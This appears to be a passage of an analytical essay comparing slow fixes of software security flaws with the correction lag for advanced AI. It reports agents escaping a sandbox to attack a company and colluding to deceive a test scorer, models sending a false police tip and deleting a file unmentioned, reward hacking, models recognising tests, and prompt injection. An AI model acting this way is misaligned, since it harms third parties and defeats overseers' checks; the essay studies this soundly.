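| Home routers | No | Sometimes | Seldom | Less often | Small |

High profits help, but they do not explain why some vendors improved security and others did not. Mozilla had far less money than Google and still gave Firefox a sandbox and background updates. Makers of business firewalls sell expensive products to customers who care about security, yet attackers still get in through basic mistakes.

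Continuing revenue may matter more than the size of the profit. A browser maker earns money from searches for as long as people use its browser, whereas a router maker is usually paid once. In Jo's formula, the router maker's *a*, the revenue at stake with each user, is therefore close to zero after the sale. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), much of the software in connected devices has no dedicated security team to update it. But firewall makers often earn money from support contracts for years, so continuing revenue alone is not enough to improve security.

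Firewall makers usually lack control of updates. Ottonello and Rizzo note that installing a patch often means stopping and restarting a system, and that some organisations can't tolerate even a short interruption. A maker gains less from writing a fix if many customers will not install it for months. Control also has to extend to every copy of the flawed code. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million Windows computers, identified shared code and multiple installations of the same program as threats to patching.

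Control over updates speeds up the delivery of fixes more than their development. Schoen found that Apple took an average of 70 days to fix flaws in the iPhone's software, while Samsung and Google's Pixel team each averaged 72 days for Android. Apple controls its whole system and Samsung depends on Google for much of its software, but this difference had almost no effect on the average time to fix a flaw. The Android samples were small, with ten flaws for Samsung and six for the Pixel.

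Concentrated ownership makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If a flaw in Chrome harms people, they know Google is responsible. Google can also spread the cost of a sandbox over a huge number of users, while a small router maker has fewer users and less of a reputation to lose. Jo's results fit this explanation, but they come from comparing browsers with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about routers.

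Expert attention was uneven. Microsoft, Apple and Google received about two-thirds of Project Zero's reports between 2019 and 2021. None of the eight device makers in CITL's study appears on Schoen's list of vendors that fixed a reported flaw. Experts concentrate on products that many people depend on, so some of the difference in attention may have resulted from a product's success rather than caused its security.

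Scrutiny achieves little without consequences. Fraunhofer FKIE (2022), a German research institute, examined home routers two years after an earlier report and found that their software's use of standard defences had hardly changed, but that there were far fewer hard-coded credentials (fixed logins built into the firmware). Perhaps makers removed these logins because an outsider can easily find one and explain the danger to a journalist, whereas few buyers have heard of standard defences such as stack canaries.

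There are too few kinds of product to separate the four explanations statistically. The improvements seem to be best explained by vendors having both control of updates and a continuing stake in their users. The makers of Chrome, Firefox and the iPhone have both, most router makers have neither, and firewall makers often have a stake in their users but don't control updates. The unfixed Pixel flaws show that even a company with both can be slow to fix flaws.

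### The limited role of law so far

Law accounts for little of the improvement up to 2026, because legislators mostly left product security to the market and licence agreements limited vendors' liability. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold there. Its first reporting duties, which cover flaws that attackers are exploiting, apply from September 2026, so they cannot explain earlier gains. As adopted, most of its other requirements apply from December 2027. They will be a useful test because router makers made so little progress without them. If these companies begin to include standard defences shortly before or after that date, the law will be the most likely reason.

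### Which drivers count as market correction

Market correction in the narrow sense includes customers who considered leaving Microsoft's web server, people who switched to Firefox, and investors who marked down vendors' shares. These pressures were real, but they were strongest where buyers had a good alternative and there had been a recent scandal. They did very little for routers, even though people could switch to a rival's product at any time. Herz argues in *Crumbling bridges* that when buyers cannot see how well a vendor maintains its software, both sides save money by neglecting maintenance. Herz works for a company that sells such information, but the router record fits the argument.

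Most of the large improvements to browsers and phones count as market corrections only in the broad sense. Google and Apple paid for sandboxes, safer languages, automatic updates and bug bounties to protect businesses that depended on people continuing to use their products. Project Zero also counts in this sense because Google pays for it, but it works by threatening to publish information, not through anyone's purchases. The same threat would work if a university or a government made it.

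Publicly funded research, volunteer repairs, legal duties and investigations like Citizen Lab's are not market correction in either sense. Attackers often gave companies a reason to act, but in those cases users had to suffer harm first.

Public research did more to develop the remedies than to get them adopted. The Air Force paid for early work on secure systems, and university researchers built Janus and StackGuard years before comparable protection reached most users. Economics predicts that companies will underinvest in such work, because anyone can use the results once they are published. Anderson reports that economists estimate only about a quarter of the ideal amount of scientific research gets done. Platform owners deserve much of the credit for putting defences into billions of devices, but some of the ideas came from researchers whose work software buyers did not fund.

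## Whether a similar delay would be tolerable for advanced AI

Whatever caused them, the corrections to Windows, browsers and Android took roughly one to two decades. That delay was tolerable partly because people could repair most of the damage and partly because attacks did not become thousands of times more powerful in the meantime. Neither condition is certain to hold for misalignment in advanced AI.

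### The case for repairing AI in use

Optimists expect AI's failures to show up when people use it. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may delete the wrong files or falsely report that it has finished. Its users complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer retrains the model. On this view, enough rounds of complaint and repair will make AI acceptably safe.

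The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they do not expect AI's effects to be small. They argue that poorly controlled AI usually makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their example is self-driving cars, where companies with better safety records have tended to do better commercially.

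They also think there will be time for repairs, because people adopt technology slowly. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and later changes in people's habits. For instance, a language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product. A model's abilities might therefore double several times before a hospital or a power company trusts it with anything dangerous.

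A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption also protects people only from harm that depends on adoption, not from damage an AI does while its developer is still testing it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) instead criticise the pessimists' evidence. They were responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors, whose own work in AI has drawn such warnings, complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments" and long parables rather than evidence. The complaint matters here because computer security is one of the pessimists' favourite analogies.

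### Does computer security teach the right lesson?

The pseudonymous security specialist elspood has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. In *Security Mindset*, elspood argues that a system will have any weakness its designers did not deliberately exclude. Developers therefore had to think of at least three ways to abuse each new feature, such as paying minus $100 to get a refund.

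Waiting for failures and repairing them did not work well in elspood's experience. One organisation hired elspood every year to test its website, which always had the same flaw: an attacker could type code into a form and have other visitors' browsers run it. The developers kept adding filters to block the latest attack, when the real solution was to make browsers display such input as text. According to elspood, the whole industry needed many examples of this type of flaw before it understood the solution.

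Advanced AI may not supply many failures to learn from. The first real case of a dangerous AI pursuing the wrong goal "has a high chance of killing us", according to elspood, who also doesn't trust investors to give a warning. The retailer TJX's share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history.

The stories about websites are good evidence of how organisations behave. The prediction about AI has much weaker support, and elspood admits relying on intuition for the chain of events that would lead to disaster.

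Yudkowsky had used computer security similarly in two dialogues that distinguish ordinary paranoia from deeper caution. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords in case someone steals it. A more cautious programmer designs the system never to store the passwords, so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions. Repairing AI after each failure would fall short of even ordinary paranoia. Yudkowsky also argues that a capable enough misaligned AI could prevent people from correcting it, leaving developers no second attempt.

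Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison in 2023 for several reasons:

- Machine learning tolerates changes that would wreck ordinary software. Developers can double a model's size or swap two neighbouring layers and it will often still work, whereas changing one bit of a program can crash it.
- Security has adversaries. A defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Training does not adapt in order to defeat its developers, so a method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time is close to a solution.
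- An AI does not have to withstand every conceivable attack. Torture or starvation could make a good person behave badly, but good people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same.

Critics replied that even neutral training might produce a misaligned AI, which could look for weaknesses in its developers' precautions as a human attacker would. Pope agrees that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, but thinks developers can avoid creating one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often ordinary training produces an AI that works against its developers. The history of software cannot show how often this would happen, because software flaws such as buffer overflows do not act to avoid detection.

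Pope's objections do less to weaken the lesson about delay. Even if AI has no adversaries, somebody still has to notice a flaw, understand it and have a reason to fix it. Those steps took most of the time in the software cases.

### A five-year lag in doublings

A delay in correcting flaws is more dangerous if the technology changes a great deal in the meantime. If AI's capability doubled every six months, for example, it would double ten times during a five-year delay, making AI about a thousand times more capable.

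METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measure that can replace the six months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives models tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR (2026) estimated how fast time horizons were growing and got different results for different periods.

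| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the illustration) | 10 | 1,000 times |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 9.3 | 640 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 13.9 | 16,000 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 20.5 | 1.5 million times |

The 131-day figure is reasonable because it reflects recent progress without depending on only the last two years. METR's confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth by a factor of between 2,600 and 137,000. The estimate dates from January, but in November Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the trend on METR's earlier chart as a doubling every four months and reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

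These multiples are not forecasts. In January METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes. If that grew 16,000-fold in five years, the model's successor could do a task that would take a person about 40 working years. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used, so nobody can say what a time horizon that long would mean. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

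Small errors in the doubling time also compound into large errors in projected growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The estimate is sturdy by most standards, but changing a doubling time of 131 days by up to 10 percent in either direction would put five-year growth anywhere from 6,500 to 46,000 times.

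Researchers also disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of its four measures, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If the acceleration is specific to the kind of work developers have trained models to do, the longer doubling times may be a better guide to AI in general.

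Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those models could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For delay, the size of this gap matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days each, AI's performance at work would reach the level of the tests in less than two years. But Naam found that the gap was widening between June and October 2026. If real abilities grow more slowly than test scores, a five-year lag covers less change than the table suggests, though five months is a short period to judge from.

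A thousandfold increase in capability also does not make a flaw a thousand times more dangerous. Pope expects existing alignment methods to keep working on more capable models with some adjustment, as they mostly have so far. In that case, a repair designed for today's models would still be useful five years later. If he is wrong, developers with a five-year lag would always be repairing flaws in systems unlike the ones they are selling.

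### Harm that can and cannot be undone

The damage a delay does also depends on whether people can recover from it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a flaw causes irreversible harm. The chance that it does so at least once in *t* years is

1 − 0.98<sup>*t*</sup>.

Compare this with a flaw that causes $50 million of recoverable losses every year. Both figures are invented.

| Delay before the flaw is corrected | Recoverable losses | Chance of irreversible harm |
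|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $100m | 4% |
| 5 years | $250m | 10% |
| 10 years | $500m | 18% |
| 20 years | $1bn | 33% |

The recoverable losses may be well worth bearing. If the flawed AI service brings its users $1 billion of benefits a year, tolerating the flaw for 20 years costs as much as withdrawing the service for one. If a proper repair is expected to take longer than a year, it would be better to keep the service running and compensate the victims. Software's long delays look tolerable partly because losses could be recovered. Companies rebuilt their servers after Code Red, and banks refunded many of their customers.

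The benefits of a technology can't justify a delay in fixing its flaws when the harm is irreversible, because compensation and later repairs come too late. Large enough harm would also end those benefits. Lengthening the delay from two years to 20 then adds 29 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is unlikely. If repairs halved it every year, starting from 2 percent, the total would stay below 4 percent however long people waited. Optimists hope for roughly this. But if the chance began at 0.5 percent and doubled each year as AI became more capable, the total would reach 1.5 percent over two years and 15 percent over five. The total depends mostly on whether developers remove danger faster than new capabilities add it.

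Nobody knows the true yearly chance, and many people would put it far below 2 percent. But some people who aren't pessimists also worry. When Pope wrote his objections, he put the chance of doom from AI at around 5 percent, which is about the total risk in the illustration after two and a half years.

### How quickly people noticed AI's flaws in 2026

Most reported AI failures are recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them as negligible or minor, 17 percent as significant and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures than minor ones. Still, the reports fit the optimists' view that flaws annoy customers and come to light quickly.

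Some of the year's more serious failures happened before customers were involved. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the sandbox meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later.

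Slow adoption could not have prevented this, because the agents were still in testing. The case also weakens Pope's claim that AI has no adversary resembling a hacker. The agents' goals were less extreme than those Yudkowsky fears, but they searched for weaknesses in the system that was checking them. A check that stops 99 percent of cheating today may stop less once such agents have studied it.

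Anthropic made a series of similar disclosures between July and October. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and in other cases had taken unintended actions on real websites. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip did little harm because the police site treated it as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

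Two months is very fast for software, where flaws often lasted for years, but it is slower relative to AI progress. On METR's trend of doubling every 131 days, the time horizon of the best models grows by almost 40 percent in two months. The delay was this long even though the flaw had resulted in a written message to the police.

### A public ranking of cheating

Buyers can now compare AIs on one kind of misbehaviour. On 1 December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not mention it.

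| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, the true rate could be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the highest and lowest figures is far too large to be chance.

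Buyers of secure software mostly lacked this kind of information. The lemons model predicts that developers will invest more in good behaviour once customers can see it, and the tracker gives them a reason to do so. The tracker can't have caused the differences it found, since it did not exist when developers trained these models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can substantially reduce a measured flaw from one version to the next.

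A buyer still has to decide which flaw matters. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. But attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against one recent Nvidia model 94.3 percent of the time. People have known about prompt injection since 2022, so the delay in correcting it has already reached four years, and it continues for some products.

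How fast a repair reaches users depends on the kind of model. Developers run the leading commercial models on their own computers and can replace them in a day, as Google can with Chrome. They also earn money from users as long as they stay. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and its developer may earn nothing from those people. Downloadable models resemble home routers in these ways, and as a group they had some of the higher rates of cheating.

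Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. It keeps its test questions secret to stop developers from training models on them.

### Flaws that cause no incident

Incidents and cheating rates are evidence about flaws that somebody can see. They would not reveal two kinds of latent flaw, and it matters a great deal which kind AI has.

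Some flaws are hard to find only because they are rare. If an agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. But if customers give the agent 100 million tasks a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times on the first day. Ordinary use exposes such flaws much faster than testing does, which supports the case for repairing AI as people use it.

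Other flaws appear only in certain circumstances. An agent might behave well until it has access to something valuable and believes nobody is watching. If ordinary work never provides that opportunity, we learn nothing from a billion harmless tasks about what the agent would do if it had one. Yudkowsky worries about this sort of misalignment, and its first visible incident might be irreversible.

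Tests can create an artificial opportunity for an AI to misbehave, but the AI may recognise them. In November, three researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, according to METR's *Notes*. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A low rate of cheating could therefore mean that a model is honest, or that it behaves honestly when it suspects a test. The results show that a good score is becoming weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous aims, although they do not show that any model has been hiding them.

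People also miss flaws that are easy to see. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity problems and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3 percent of all records of a well-known test and in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and conditions, so the true undercount may be smaller than these figures suggest. But some of the cheating was searching the internet for published answers, which is not hard to recognise when reading the record.

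Visible cheating may be a sign of something worse, but this is still uncertain. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating predicts worse behaviour when the stakes rise. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August, which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If minor cheating and dangerous misalignment have a common cause, customers who punish cheating also help to prevent misalignment. Otherwise, a developer could eliminate cheating without fixing the more dangerous flaw.

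### Whether AI can shorten its own correction lag

AI searches in 2026 found software flaws that people had missed for up to 27 years. AI might also help find misalignment, but its findings would be harder to verify. When a model produces an attack meant to take over a computer, another program can run it to test whether it works. There is no such check for whether an AI has the aims its developers intended.

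Training works best where a computer can mark the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much alignment research requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Researchers can sometimes replace judgement with an automatic check. Both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, so in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants a known opportunity to cheat in each task and uses a program to detect whether the agent takes it. This makes it easy to run many tests, but they find only the types of cheating that somebody thought to plant, the same weakness elspood saw in lists of known attacks.

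A fault can also persist after it is caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat that had passed, 94 percent cheated too, as did 34 percent of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none).

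If misbehaviour spreads between AI agents, a developer has to stop them from learning it from one another as well as detect each case. Software has a similar problem, since attackers can learn about a flaw once it is published, but a patched program doesn't become vulnerable again because another program is vulnerable.

Containing flaws in advanced AI may be easier to speed up than fixing them. METR's researchers have built a monitor that checks an agent's actions one by one and blocks the dangerous ones, and they have published evidence that it works, along with its remaining gaps. Like a sandbox, such a monitor could protect people from a flaw that nobody has found yet. But agents sometimes get out of sandboxes, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

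Even much faster repair may not be enough, because AI also speeds up AI development. Newsroom America mentions a METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If AI tools cut a five-year correction lag to two and a half years, but also cut capability's doubling time from six months to three, the lag would still span ten doublings. To make the delay safer in this sense, AI would have to help people find and repair its flaws more than it helps them build its successors, and so far it has been better at work that computers can check.
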